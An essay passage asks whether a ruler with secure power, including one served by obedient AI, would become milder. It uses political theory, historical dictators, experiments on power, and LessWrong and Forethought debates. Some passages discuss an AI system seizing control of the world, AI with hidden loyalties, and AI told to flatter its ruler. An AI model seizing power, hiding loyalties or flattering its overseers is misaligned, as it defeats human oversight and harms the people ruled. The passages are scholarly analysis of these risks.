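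Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo in the same years, which makes this an unusually good comparison, but the two countries differed in more than the number of supporters he needed. He and his agents regarded the Congolese as inferior, and he never went to the Congo. He also faced some checks on his power there. A campaign by missionaries and journalists eventually turned foreign governments and the Belgian parliament against him, and in 1908 he had to hand the colony over to the Belgian state.

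### When nobody has to be paid

Now let the coalition shrink to nobody. In the example, the ruler's total payments are

100 / (3 − 2 × W/100)

where W is the number of supporters he needs. As W gets smaller, the total falls towards 33.3. Somebody who had studied rulers with 50, 5 and 1 supporters would see the curve flatten out and conclude that a ruler with none would spend about a third of his budget on keeping power. In fact he would spend nothing, because there is nobody to pay.

 

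If supporters looked ten years ahead instead of three, the payments would level off at about a tenth of the budget, and they would still stop abruptly when the last supporter became unnecessary. A single person able to defect could demand a large share of everything the country has, but the ruler would keep it all if no such person remained.

Until now, every ruler has needed people to carry the weapons, pass on the orders and produce the wealth. Rulers have often tried to find helpers with no interests of their own. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys from abroad and trained them as soldiers, expecting men without local families to be loyal only to their master. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, took the country for themselves.

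Machines like those in Forethought's scenario could succeed where the Mamluks failed, if they do whatever the ruler tells them. Each one that replaces a colonel or a tax inspector removes someone who could have asked the ruler for something. If machines also produce most of the wealth, the ruler loses another reason to look after people. In selectorate theory, even a selfish ruler limits his taxes, because people who lose everything they earn stop working. Some governments funded by oil already depend much less on their people's work. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per head after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor.

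The change would probably be gradual. For some time the machines would need engineers, and anyone able to alter their instructions could turn them against the ruler. Those engineers would then be his winning coalition. If there were five of them, he would be like the ruler with five supporters, and they would become extremely rich. He would have a strong incentive to make them unnecessary too. If the machines turned out to have goals of their own, he would depend on them, and his power would still be checked.

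If machines that simply followed orders replaced a ruler's human helpers, people would lose some protection, because human helpers sometimes refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The local commanders had armed men ready but let the marchers pass, and the government fell within weeks.

But helpers have also carried out terrible orders when they could easily have refused. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered to excuse any man who didn't feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted the offer at once. Helpers can even make an order worse. When Stalin ordered a mass operation against "anti-Soviet elements" in 1937, the original plan allowed for about 76,000 executions. Regional police chiefs asked for higher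 limits, Moscow usually agreed, and the police eventually shot almost 390,000 people. Some of those chiefs wanted to look zealous or were afraid of looking weak, motives that machines without careers would not have had.

So replacing people with machines would remove a restraint on some orders and a source of extra violence in others. Which effect matters more depends on what the ruler orders. Selectorate theory can't predict those orders once he needs no supporters, because it explains a ruler's conduct by what he must do to stay in power, and he would no longer have to do anything to stay there.

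The other evidence doesn't cover this case either. The leaders in Rus's research and the punishers in Bonn held power for about an hour in a laboratory that someone else ran. The Brazilian mayors had judges above them, Stalin needed his police, and Leopold lost the Congo to a parliament. Conduct generally got worse as the checks on these people weakened, which is a reason to worry about anyone approaching total power, but it doesn't show what people do when no check is left.

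In the example, a ruler with 50 supporters has 50 to spend as he likes, one with five has 65.5, and one with none has the full 100. The fewer supporters a ruler needs, the more his own wishes matter. If the ruler with no supporters cared whether people had clean water, he could provide it for the whole country and still have 60 left.

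## Whether secure power would make a ruler milder

Some people think a ruler who needed no supporters, and so could do whatever he wanted, would mostly want to be kind. They argue that nearly every tyrant on record was afraid of people who could take his throne and often his life, so he spied on them, purged them and terrorised anyone who might help them. If fear caused most of the cruelty, a ruler with secure power, meaning power no one could take away, should be less cruel than the rulers below him on the curve. Extending the curve upward would then get the direction wrong.

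Fear of losing power would also explain why rulers so often behaved worse as their power grew, because losing it became more dangerous too. A deposed dictator is far more likely to be executed than a mayor who loses an election. Great power and great danger have usually come together, so it is hard to tell from historical cases which of the two made rulers behave worse.

### How rulers lose power

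In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
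| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Most of the dictators who fell this way fell to people they worked with. The figures leave out those who died of natural causes in office, and they don't show how likely a dictator was to fall in a given year. But they do show that insiders are the main danger, and an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, as Forethought describes it, would largely remove that danger. A ruler of the whole world would also have no foreign armies to worry about.

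The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. The University of Cambridge reported in 2011 that 22% of them died violently and 15% were murdered, or about 10 murders for every 1,000 years of rule. At that rate, a king who reigned for twenty years had roughly an 18% chance of being murdered. The most common motive was succession. In 969, for example, the wife and chief general of the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II murdered him in his bedroom, and the general took the crown.

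None of this shows that danger made rulers cruel. To test that, we need a case in which the danger changed, and the Ottoman dynasty offers a rough one. Any son of a sultan could claim the throne, so new sultans commonly killed their brothers. Mehmed III had nineteen of his strangled in 1595. During the seventeenth century, the throne began to pass to the oldest man in the family, and sultans confined their male relatives to the palace. The killings became much rarer, which could have happened without the sultans becoming any kinder.

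### Why repression feeds fear

A frightened ruler may use force to make himself safer and end up more frightened. The economist Ronald Wintrobe, in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book on dictatorship, points out that a dictator can't find out what his subjects really think of him, whether he threatens them or pays them. People who fear punishment hide their discontent, so the more he represses them, the less he knows how many enemies he has. *The economics of dictatorship* quotes Wintrobe's companion principle, the people's dilemma, which is that subjects want the dictator to believe they love him because only then are they safe from him. He can therefore learn very little from their applause.

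In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in the town of Timişoara. As Svolik recounts, the crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries and then sent in the security forces, but the army soon refused to keep using force. Within days a firing squad shot him and his wife. He probably wouldn't have called the rally if he had known what his subjects thought.

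*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models the problem formally. Once a regime is repressive enough to hide the ruler's popularity from him, he has to choose between cracking down on a threat that may not exist and ignoring one that may be real. Elections with limited competition can help him by revealing some of the discontent. He may want more or less repression than Wintrobe's dilemma alone would suggest, depending on how easily he can build up his police.

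Secure power would solve this problem, because a ruler whom nobody can remove doesn't need to know who hates him. Whether he would then stop repressing people depends on why he was doing it. Wintrobe's earlier article, *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), contrasts a dictator who wants palaces and Swiss bank accounts with one who wants as much power over the population as he can get. The first represses people to stay in office, so he could stop once his power was secure. The second would have no reason to stop, because he wanted office in order to control people.

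A ruler might not feel secure, either. Forethought warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so a ruler who had replaced his generals with them might worry that they also obeyed someone else.

### The bandit who stays

Security could restrain even a ruler who cares about nobody. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson compared roving bandits with stationary ones. Roving bandits take everything they find, since another gang will take whatever they leave. People who expect this don't plant or build much, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other gangs out. He earns more by taking a regular share as a tax and paying for order and other public goods that make his subjects more productive.

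How a ruler treats his subjects depends heavily on how long he expects to last. Suppose a farmer's herd is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to fall in five years would get 50 by taxing the herd and 100 by seizing it, so he seizes it. One who expects to rule for twenty years would get 200 in tax, so he taxes it instead. Olson adds that because succession in a dictatorship is always uncertain, autocracies rarely do well economically for long. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, the economist Eli Dourado spells out that, other things equal, autocrats who feel secure should set lower taxes than those who fear a coup.

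McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, worked out how far self-interest limits what such a ruler takes. A simple version shows the idea. Let t be the tax rate, and suppose that people work less as it rises, so that output is 1 − t. A ruler who lives on taxes alone collects

t × (1 − t)

which is largest when t is 50%. Above that rate, the fall in output costs him more than the higher tax brings in.

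Now suppose that he also owns a fraction s of private income, the part left after tax. His total income is

t × (1 − t) + s × (1 − t)²

and the rate that maximises it is

t = (1 − 2s) / (2 × (1 − s))

as long as s is no more than a half.

| Ruler's share of private income | Tax rate he chooses | Output | Ruler's total income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
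| A quarter | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rulers in the first and last rows are equally selfish, but the last ruler's subjects are twice as well off. He takes no tax because a tax would reduce his income as an owner by more than it raised. McGuire and Olson prove a similar result for democracies. If a ruling majority earns a large enough fraction of the country's income, which they call a "super-encompassing" interest, it redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

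All of this restraint depends on people being able to work less. If machines produce the same output whatever people do, output is 1 at every tax rate. The ruler who lives on taxes then collects t, and the ruler who owns half of private income gets t + 0.5 × (1 − t). Both amounts are largest at a tax rate of 100%. Owning more of the economy no longer makes a ruler gentler. Expecting to rule for longer doesn't either, because he can seize the herd in the first year and have machines look after it.

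This would happen well before people became useless. Suppose that machines produce a fixed part of output, m, and people produce the rest, which still shrinks as taxes rise. A ruler who lives on taxes and applies one rate to everything collects

t × (1 − (1 − m) × t)

The ruler's best tax rate is 50% when people produce everything, 67% when machines account for a quarter of potential output, and 100% once machines account for half. If he could tax the machines separately, he would still leave people half of what they produced themselves. But their half would matter less and less to him, and he might do better by clearing people off the land to make room for more machines. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, warns that as AI replaces the need for humans, it could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any earlier ones.

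Olson's argument therefore applies to secure rulers who live off their subjects, but not to one who doesn't need them. Such a ruler would gain less from exploiting people and lose less from harming them, so how he treated them would depend more on whether he cared about them.

### The argument that security improves people

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay also on LessWrong, Seth Herd (2026) imagines one person in command of an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. The ASI obeys him and has no rival. Herd argues that this person probably would care.

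Herd assumes that most people wish others more good than ill, and that whether they act on it depends largely on their circumstances. People behave worse when they feel threatened or have to compete. Past rulers competed constantly, and losing could mean death or torture for them and their families. Herd concludes that secure power is "in many ways the inverse of the psychological situation" that historians and psychologists have studied, so their results can't simply be extended to it.

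The superintelligence would also make generosity easier, because the ruler could make everyone rich without giving up anything he would notice. And it would give him accurate information, whereas earlier rulers heard what their officials thought it safe to say. Herd gives the example of a Soviet party chief who promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. Herd thinks famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice did.

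Herd expects that over decades or centuries of safety, the ruler would hear criticism, think about what he really values and become a better person. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%. The worst cases involve a ruler who has little empathy or enjoys others' suffering. Herd would still prefer that nobody built a superintelligence until people understood it better, but he thinks one ruler would be less dangerous than a world in which many people could each invent new weapons.

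These percentages are guesses, as Herd more or less admits, since he could find no better evidence in either direction. His longest historical example is Russian serfdom. He argues that nobles were greedy much more often than sadistic, but says that everything he knows about the subject came from asking two AI models. His argument still deserves attention because he correctly identifies something every past ruler lacked and gives a reason why it should matter.

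One commenter on the essay compared it to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that finding a motive other than sadism doesn't excuse the powerful, since most people feel greed and lust, and decent people don't hurt others to satisfy them. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive for someone whose AI could produce everything, and that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism. Herd's reply addresses greed better than pleasure, because a ruler who enjoys humiliating people can't get the same enjoyment from a machine that makes him richer.

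Herd also debated the question with a writer who uses the name cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). There, cousin_it argues that a ruler may harm people he doesn't need, as the early United States harmed the Native Americans. Herd replies that Americans wanted the Native Americans' land, while a ruler with a superintelligence would not have to take land from anyone. But cousin_it doubts that a ruler with plenty to spare would spend it on humanity as it is, when he could create new creatures that pleased him more. In the comments, cousin_it adds that if people were good enough by nature, they would already have ended homelessness, because they could do it easily.

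Herd thinks that even 1% of such an economy's output would make people materially better off than they have ever been, so very little goodwill would be enough. He says few people give nothing to charity. That may be true over a lifetime, but many people give nothing in a single dictator game, and a ruler of the world might make the important decision only once.

Another commenter doubted that safety improves people. They thought people usually make moral progress because something has gone wrong for them, and that very comfortable people tend to look for distractions instead. They imagined a three-year-old ruler whose AI grants his every wish, and who never faces a difficulty or matures unless he asks to. Few people would expect that child to grow into the best version of himself, and an adult ruler could be in much the same position.

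The commenter also read Herd as assuming that the ruler has a small chance each day of asking for the help that would make him wiser, so over centuries he almost certainly will. But on any day he might instead ask for a change to himself that makes him lose interest in that help for good. If the daily chances of the wise request and the bad one are a and b, both small, the wise request comes first with a probability of about a/(a + b), however long he lives. If the bad request is twice as likely as the wise one, that probability is one in three.

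Herd replied that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values, because an average person's goodwill, backed by enormous power, would already produce good results. This fits badly with his essay, which says that a ruler's initial values are unlikely to determine the long-term outcome. Without the claim that rulers improve, his case depends on who gets the power and whether that person stays as decent as before.

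A third objection was that many people today are in no physical danger and still worry constantly about what others think of them. A secure dictator might therefore try to control culture and opinion to keep people admiring him. Herd accepted this concern but thought it much milder than the fear of torture. He added that the simplest way to win people's good opinion is to give them what they want. But Wintrobe's dilemma would return in another form, because a ruler who wanted sincere affection could not trust praise from people who were completely in his power. If he asked an honest superintelligence how many of them meant it, he might learn that fewer did than he had hoped.

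### Rulers who came close

No one has had perfectly secure power, but some rulers have been much safer than others. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten to replace them, from established autocrats, whose allies no longer can. Stalin became an established autocrat through his purges. Historians date a similar change in Mao to 1958, when he stopped listening to interests within the system and began overriding them. So each man's earlier years can serve as a comparison for his later ones.

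Stalin's executions fell after he had destroyed everyone who might have opposed him, as the argument from security predicts. Soviet police records list 353,074 executions for political crimes in 1937 and 328,618 in 1938, but only 2,552 in 1939. Other kinds of cruelty continued. In 1940 his police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, who aren't included in those totals. In 1944 he deported almost the whole Chechen and Ingush peoples, roughly half a million men, women and children. The number of prisoners in his camps and labour colonies peaked at about 2.5 million around 1950, when no colleague had seriously threatened him for more than a decade.

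In the last months of Stalin's life, his police were torturing doctors to make them confess to a plot against Soviet leaders. One can say that he still didn't feel secure, and that this explains the cruelty of his later years. That explanation is consistent with the theory but makes it much less reassuring, because a future ruler might not feel secure either, even if his position is.

Executions may instead have fallen because Stalin had few targets left. The same explanation could apply to other dictators who became less violent. Francisco Franco's government executed tens of thousands of people during and just after the Spanish Civil War and far fewer in later decades, but by then most of his active opponents were dead, in exile or too frightened to act.

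Mao's case suggests the opposite. He had already killed hundreds of thousands of people in the early 1950s, but his worst disaster, the Great Leap Forward, began in 1958, just as his colleagues were losing their power to restrain him. Frantz and her coauthors studied many dictatorships and found that repression rises as a leader gathers power. Neither settles the matter, because gathering power makes enemies, and the harm may come from the struggle for power rather than from holding it securely.

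A better test would compare leaders who are equally powerful but not equally safe. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that leaders who come to power in a coup are removed sooner than leaders who extend their rule by manipulating the system from within. If security makes rulers milder, the second group should be less violent once established, but the comparison is about how long leaders last, not how they treat people.

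Hereditary monarchs make a more promising comparison, since many of them never had to fight for power. Eisner found that the murder of monarchs became rare after the sixteenth century. If fear made kings cruel, they should have become milder as they became safer. In some ways they did, and several monarchs abolished judicial torture in the eighteenth century. But Eisner suggests that kings became safer because stronger legal systems came to govern succession. Those systems also limited what kings could do, so kings became safer and more constrained at the same time.

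The Qianlong emperor was secure in power and faced far fewer legal limits. He inherited his throne, and nobody came close to removing him in 63 years. He cancelled the land tax for the whole empire several times, and most of his subjects probably had little reason to think him cruel. But in the 1750s he ordered his generals to exterminate the Dzungars, a Mongol people who had rebelled against him. Most of the several hundred thousand Dzungars died, many from smallpox, and others fled or became slaves.

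### What fear doesn't explain

The Dzungars had fought the emperor, but secure rulers have also attacked people who posed no danger to them, because of a doctrine. French Protestants had not rebelled on any scale since 1629, and Louis XIV was the most powerful king in Europe when he banned their worship in 1685. His soldiers moved into Protestant homes and mistreated the families until they converted, and perhaps 200,000 people fled the country. In the debate with Herd, cousin_it expects a well-meaning overlord to impose a modern creed in a similar way, for example by trying to "cure" gay people.

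Guriev and Treisman describe mass terror and indoctrination as tools that Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot used to keep power. A secure ruler wouldn't need such tools, but the need to keep power doesn't explain everything these men did. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, most of them from countries Germany had invaded, and the murders did nothing to protect Hitler from his rivals. Nazi doctrine described the Jews as a deadly enemy. A ruler who believes in an imaginary enemy can be afraid however safe he is, and more power only makes him more able to act on that belief.

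Indifference doesn't depend on fear either. A ruler might flood an inhabited valley because he wanted a lake there, without wishing anyone harm. As for pleasure in cruelty, Herd thinks fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others. He accepts that such people are more common in positions of power, so the overall rate is a poor estimate of how likely a ruler is to be sadistic.

Secure power would also remove the fear of losing office, which makes rulers correct their mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because voters would punish a government that let people starve, and the government would learn of the starvation early from newspapers. Herd's ruler wouldn't face voters, but he could learn of a famine from a superintelligence.

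Mao was also warned about his policies. In the summer of 1959, when the Great Leap Forward was already causing hunger and Mao had recently begun to scale it back, his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about its failures. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and dismissed him. The party then returned to the policies that had caused the hunger, and the famine was at its worst in 1960.

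Mao may have read Peng's letter as a bid for power, in which case a completely secure ruler might have taken the advice. But the letter also hurt his pride, which can happen even to a ruler no one can remove. Herd thinks a ruler strong enough to seize control would be unlikely to cut himself off from the truth on purpose. In a footnote to the same essay, though, he expects such rulers to tell their AI to flatter them, because people dislike painful questions. Herd's ruler would only have to change an instruction to avoid criticism, whereas Mao had to get rid of Peng in front of the whole party leadership.

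## Whether power changes people or reveals them

In 1959 Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai for criticising him, which another leader in his position might not have done. Perhaps years of power had made Mao less able to take criticism. Perhaps he had always hated it, and by then he could punish people for it. Or perhaps people who hate criticism are more likely than others to end up in charge of a revolutionary party.

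Shift, amplification and selection are three possible explanations for how powerful people behave. Shift means that power changes everyone in the same direction. Amplification means that power frees people to act on traits they already have, so kind people behave more kindly and selfish people more selfishly. Selection means that people with certain traits are more likely to gain power. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about a ruler of the world.

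To see how they differ, give each person a score for how harmful their conduct is:

y = m + s × z

Here z is how harmful a person's character is compared with the average, in standard deviations, m is the average conduct score, and s is how strongly character shows in conduct. With little power, m is set to 0 and s to 1. Conduct counts as catastrophic if its score is above 1.645 and exceptionally good if it is below −1.645. On a bell curve with these values, 5% of people fall into each group. The sizes of the changes in the table are invented.

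| What happens | Catastrophic rulers | Exceptionally good rulers | Average conduct if an experimenter hands out power at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power has no effect | 5% | 5% | Unchanged |
| Shift: m rises to 0.5 | 13% | 2% | Worse |
| Amplification: s rises to 2 | 21% | 21% | Unchanged |
| Selection: the worst 5% are four times as likely to gain power | 17% | 4% | Unchanged |

An experimenter who compared only averages would notice shift and miss the other two, although in this example amplification produces the most catastrophic rulers.

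Shift would keep making the average ruler worse until the curve levelled off or reversed. Amplification would widen the spread. As s grows, the share of catastrophic rulers in the example approaches half, because everyone even slightly worse than average eventually crosses the threshold. If most people's characters were on the good side of zero, as Herd believes, most of them would become very good rulers instead. Selection depends on how people get power, not how much they get, so it would not matter for a ruler chosen by lottery.

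### The same power given to different people

Psychologists distinguish people with a communal orientation, who try to respond to others' needs, from people with an exchange orientation, who keep track of what they give and get back. In *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) gave both kinds of people subtle reminders of power. In one study, some students sat in a professor's chair behind the desk and others in the visitor's chair. They then chose how much of a set of tasks to do themselves, leaving the rest for another student. Across three studies, reminders of power made communal people act more responsibly towards others and exchange-oriented people act more in their own interest.

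Selection can't explain this result, because the researchers decided who got the reminder. But the power was slight, and other laboratories have had trouble repeating several well-known studies that used similarly subtle cues.

In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) studied moral identity, which is how much it matters to someone to be caring, fair and honest. In their experiment, students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day. Each then took up to 10 points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance in a lottery, but there would be no lottery if the students took too much in total.

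| Approximate points taken | Weak moral identity | Strong moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about an ordinary day | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Wrote about having power | 7.5 | 5.5 |

The two groups behaved alike until they thought about power, and then moved about equally far in opposite directions, so the average barely changed. DeCelles and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of working adults. Participants in the experiment may have guessed what the study was about, a weakness Sturm and Antonakis see in all such memory tasks.

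In the Swiss money game, honesty did not protect leaders in this way. So power may amplify some good traits and override others, and researchers would have to test each trait separately.

The same person may also behave differently from day to day. In *Out of Control!?*, Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues (2015) had 84 Belgian students remember either having power or being under someone else's power. Some students then did a tiring task that required self-control, and all of them got a chance to help somebody. Among students with a weaker moral identity, tiredness reduced helping only if they felt powerful. Joosten and colleagues think people need some power before they feel free to refuse. They found the same pattern among employees whose colleagues rated how helpful they were. The laboratory result should be treated with caution, because 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on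 tired self-control in 2016 and found almost no effect.

### Leaders who died in office

All of this evidence concerns small favours and lottery tickets. If something like amplification also happens in government, who the ruler is should matter more when the ruler has fewer constraints.

Economic growth affects who leads, so comparing growth under different leaders wouldn't show whether leaders affect growth. Voters tend to re-elect incumbents during booms, and fast growth makes coups less likely. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the economy, so if growth changes unusually often when they occur, the likely cause is the change of leader.

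They found 57 suitable deaths between 1945 and 2000, and compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Since growth always fluctuates, they asked whether it changed by more than the country's normal fluctuations would produce. Let J be the average squared change divided by the squared change that normal fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. It was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats. The effect on growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better, θ, follows from

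θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / T

where σ is the usual yearly fluctuation in growth (6 percentage points) and T is the number of years on each side (5). This assumes that a successor resembles the dead leader no more than any other leader would. For all leaders θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. Jones and Olken put it at 2.1 for autocrats and detected no effect for democrats. Over twenty years, an extra 2.1 points a year would leave a country about 50% richer than it would otherwise have been. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature.

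On average, growth hardly changed after a leader died. It rose after some deaths and fell after others. In China, for example, it averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. This fits amplification better than shift, but the study could easily have missed a shift, because if absolute power made every autocrat worse by the same amount, the successor would be just as bad and growth would stay the same.

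Jones and Olken tested one version of Acton's claim. If holding office gradually corrupts people, economic growth should improve most after the death of a long-serving leader, but they found no such relation.

Growth is also a limited measure of how a ruler treats people. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are so rare that 57 deaths might be too few to show a change.

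### Kings who inherited their power

Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, point out two gaps in this design. A leader's death determines when the leader changes, but not who takes over. Jones and Olken also had to infer a leader's quality from growth rather than observe it directly. European monarchies offer a way around both problems, because a king's heir took the throne regardless of ability, and historians have written extensively about how able each one was.

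Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 monarchs of 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. They started from ratings of mental ability by the historian Frederick Adams Woods, who may have thought some kings clever because their countries did well. To avoid this bias, they used only the differences in ability that inbreeding could predict. Royal families had married their relatives for centuries, and nobody at the time knew that this tended to make their children less able.

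Carlos II of Spain had an inbreeding coefficient of about 25 percent, roughly that of a child of a brother and sister. Half of that came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the rest from earlier marriages between relatives. A king's inbreeding was settled before his birth, so the success of his reign can't have caused it.

Because dynasties might still have married relatives when their states were already in trouble, Ottinger and Voigtländer repeated the analysis using only inbreeding from earlier generations, and the results held. A monarch one standard deviation more able expanded the state's territory by 16% and its urban population by 14%. Ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other bodies seriously limited the monarch.

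An earlier version of the study covered 331 monarchs. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary, 120 were clearly capable, 124 clearly incapable and 87 neither, so a country with an unconstrained monarchy was about as likely to get a clearly incapable ruler as a clearly capable one.

Neither study shows that weak constraints change a ruler's mind. A parliament that blocks a foolish king's war limits the effect of his foolishness, even if he remains just as foolish. Parliaments also weren't randomly assigned to countries, so states with constrained rulers may have differed in other ways. Able rulers aren't necessarily kind, either. When a king gained 16% more territory, somebody else usually lost it, and a very able ruler with cruel aims would be worse than an incompetent one.

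### Who gets power

Selection could make powerful people look bad even if power changed nobody. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) looked for this effect across five studies. They used a questionnaire to measure dominance, a tendency to get one's way by being forceful, and then looked at dishonesty.

| Participants | Measure of dishonesty | Source of power | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with power |
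|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 students | High dice throws reported for raffle tickets | Not studied | .26 | |
| 179 working adults | Claiming 14 or more from dice that always totalled 12 | Their jobs | .22 | .17 |
| 141 students | Excusing dishonest behaviour in a questionnaire | Random role as manager or assistant | .22 | −.15 |
| 178 working adults | Claiming to have solved impossible puzzles | Random memory task | .18 | .08 |
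| 664 adults, 500 of them employed | Breaking Covid-19 rules | Their jobs | .14 | .09 |

Dominant people were more dishonest in every study. Powerful people were clearly more dishonest only when their power came from their jobs, and people with power at work were also more dominant. When people were assigned power at random, managers if anything made fewer excuses than assistants. Selection would produce this pattern if dominant people were more likely to get powerful jobs.

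Kim and Guinote emphasise that after they accounted for dominance, power at work was no longer statistically significantly related to dishonesty. But the estimates for power fell by only 17% in the dice study and 15% in the Covid study. Dominance therefore explains a small part of the difference, and the rest could come from power, some other trait or chance. Kim and Guinote also measured dominance in people who already had their jobs. If being in charge makes people more forceful, some of the apparent selection is a change caused by power.

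Other experiments with random assignment suggest the opposite. Giurge and colleagues found that leaders with more followers were less principled in their moral reasoning, and power increased antisocial choices in the Swiss game. One difference is that Kim and Guinote told their managers that the role reflected experience and skill, which may have made the managers feel responsible.

Wanting power wasn't itself linked to dishonesty in these studies. People who felt that others respected their abilities tended to hold senior jobs and enjoy managing, but they were no more dishonest than anyone else.

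In the Covid study, people with power at work scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on dominance. This difference matters more at the extremes. If dominance follows a bell curve, about 10% of workers with power would be as dominant as the top 5% of those without it. People who rule countries have usually gone through several rounds of this kind of selection. Kim and Guinote cite a study of the British civil service in which more senior managers were more dominant.

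### A thousand mayors or one ruler

Suppose 5% of people would rule catastrophically. If a thousand towns pick their mayors at random, about fifty will get bad ones, and rarely fewer than 35 or more than 65. If the world picks a single ruler at random, there is a 5% chance of catastrophe everywhere. In both cases the average person has a 5% chance of living under a terrible ruler. But people in the fifty unlucky towns can move away, and people in the other 950 can learn from what happened there.

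Now suppose that these people are four times as likely as others to gain power. The chance that the world's ruler is one of them becomes

(0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95) = 0.17

or about 17%. The result depends heavily on the multiplier.

| How likely such people are to gain power, compared with others | Chance that the ruler is one of them |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 2.6% |
| Equally likely | 5% |
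| Twice as likely | 9.5% |
| Four times as likely | 17% |
| Sixteen times as likely | 46% |

If such people were twice as likely as others to win each contest, four contests in a row would produce a multiplier of sixteen.

A country with a thousand mayors can plan around the average effect of power, because the good and bad mayors partly balance out. A single ruler has no others to balance against, so even if power makes people slightly worse on average, that ruler might become much better or monstrous. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper that tries to estimate each national leader's contribution to growth, makes a similar criticism of Jones and Olken's result, that it shows leaders matter in general but gives people little information about the leader they have.

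### Who would take over the world

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note for Forethought, compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI system that seizes it for itself. Davidson thought the AI models of the time were kinder and more honest than most people, because developers had rewarded them for good behaviour, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness.

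But a person or AI system that seized power would not be typical. If an AI system did so, its developers had evidently failed to make it cooperative, and they may have failed to give it good values too. A person who seized power would probably be unusually self-obsessed, with traits from what psychologists call the dark triad: narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. People vary enormously in how moral they are, so this person could be far worse than average. Davidson adds that people are more likely than AI systems to hurt others out of sadism or revenge. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he isn't very confident.

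He also gives reasons to doubt this. Nobody knows much about what future AI systems will value, so the ones that took over might be very bad. Developers may train them mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and such systems could use the future for things of no value to anyone. A human ruler would also have less reason to mistreat people once his power was secure.

Davidson argues that whether somebody seizes power depends less on how good his goals are than on how much he respects the law and other people's freedom. Selection might therefore favour confident reformers as well as narcissists. A person who sincerely wanted to end poverty and trusted nobody else to do it might take over the world without enjoying anyone's suffering.

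One reply is that seizing power with AI would select for different traits than politics did. Earlier dictators had to outmanoeuvre rivals and dominate people for years. Someone with control of a very capable AI system might mainly need technical understanding, foresight and a position at the right company. This is a good reason not to apply the multiplier from twentieth-century dictators to the future.

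The multiplier would not necessarily be lower. The person would still have to be willing to take control of billions of people who had not agreed to it. Past dictators also needed followers, which kept out anyone too erratic or unpleasant to attract them. Such a person could succeed with machines to do their followers' work.

### Choosing whom to imitate

Someone who wanted to put a human imitation in charge could avoid much of this selection by imitating a person who had never sought power, though the people who control the technology might prefer to imitate themselves. In the invented example, drawing a name at random would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 17% to 5%. Whoever makes the choice might hope to reduce it further by watching how candidates behave with a little power.

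If power shifts everyone by the same amount, testing candidates before they have power is useful, because the one who starts out best will also end up best. But if power amplifies traits, the important differences may not show until candidates have it. In DeCelles and colleagues' experiment, people with weak and strong moral identities took the same number of points after writing about an ordinary day, so an observer could not have told them apart by their behaviour.

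In Kim and Guinote's Covid study, dominance was unrelated to rule-breaking among people without power at work but clearly related to it among people with power. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .053), so this result only weakly supports the same conclusion.

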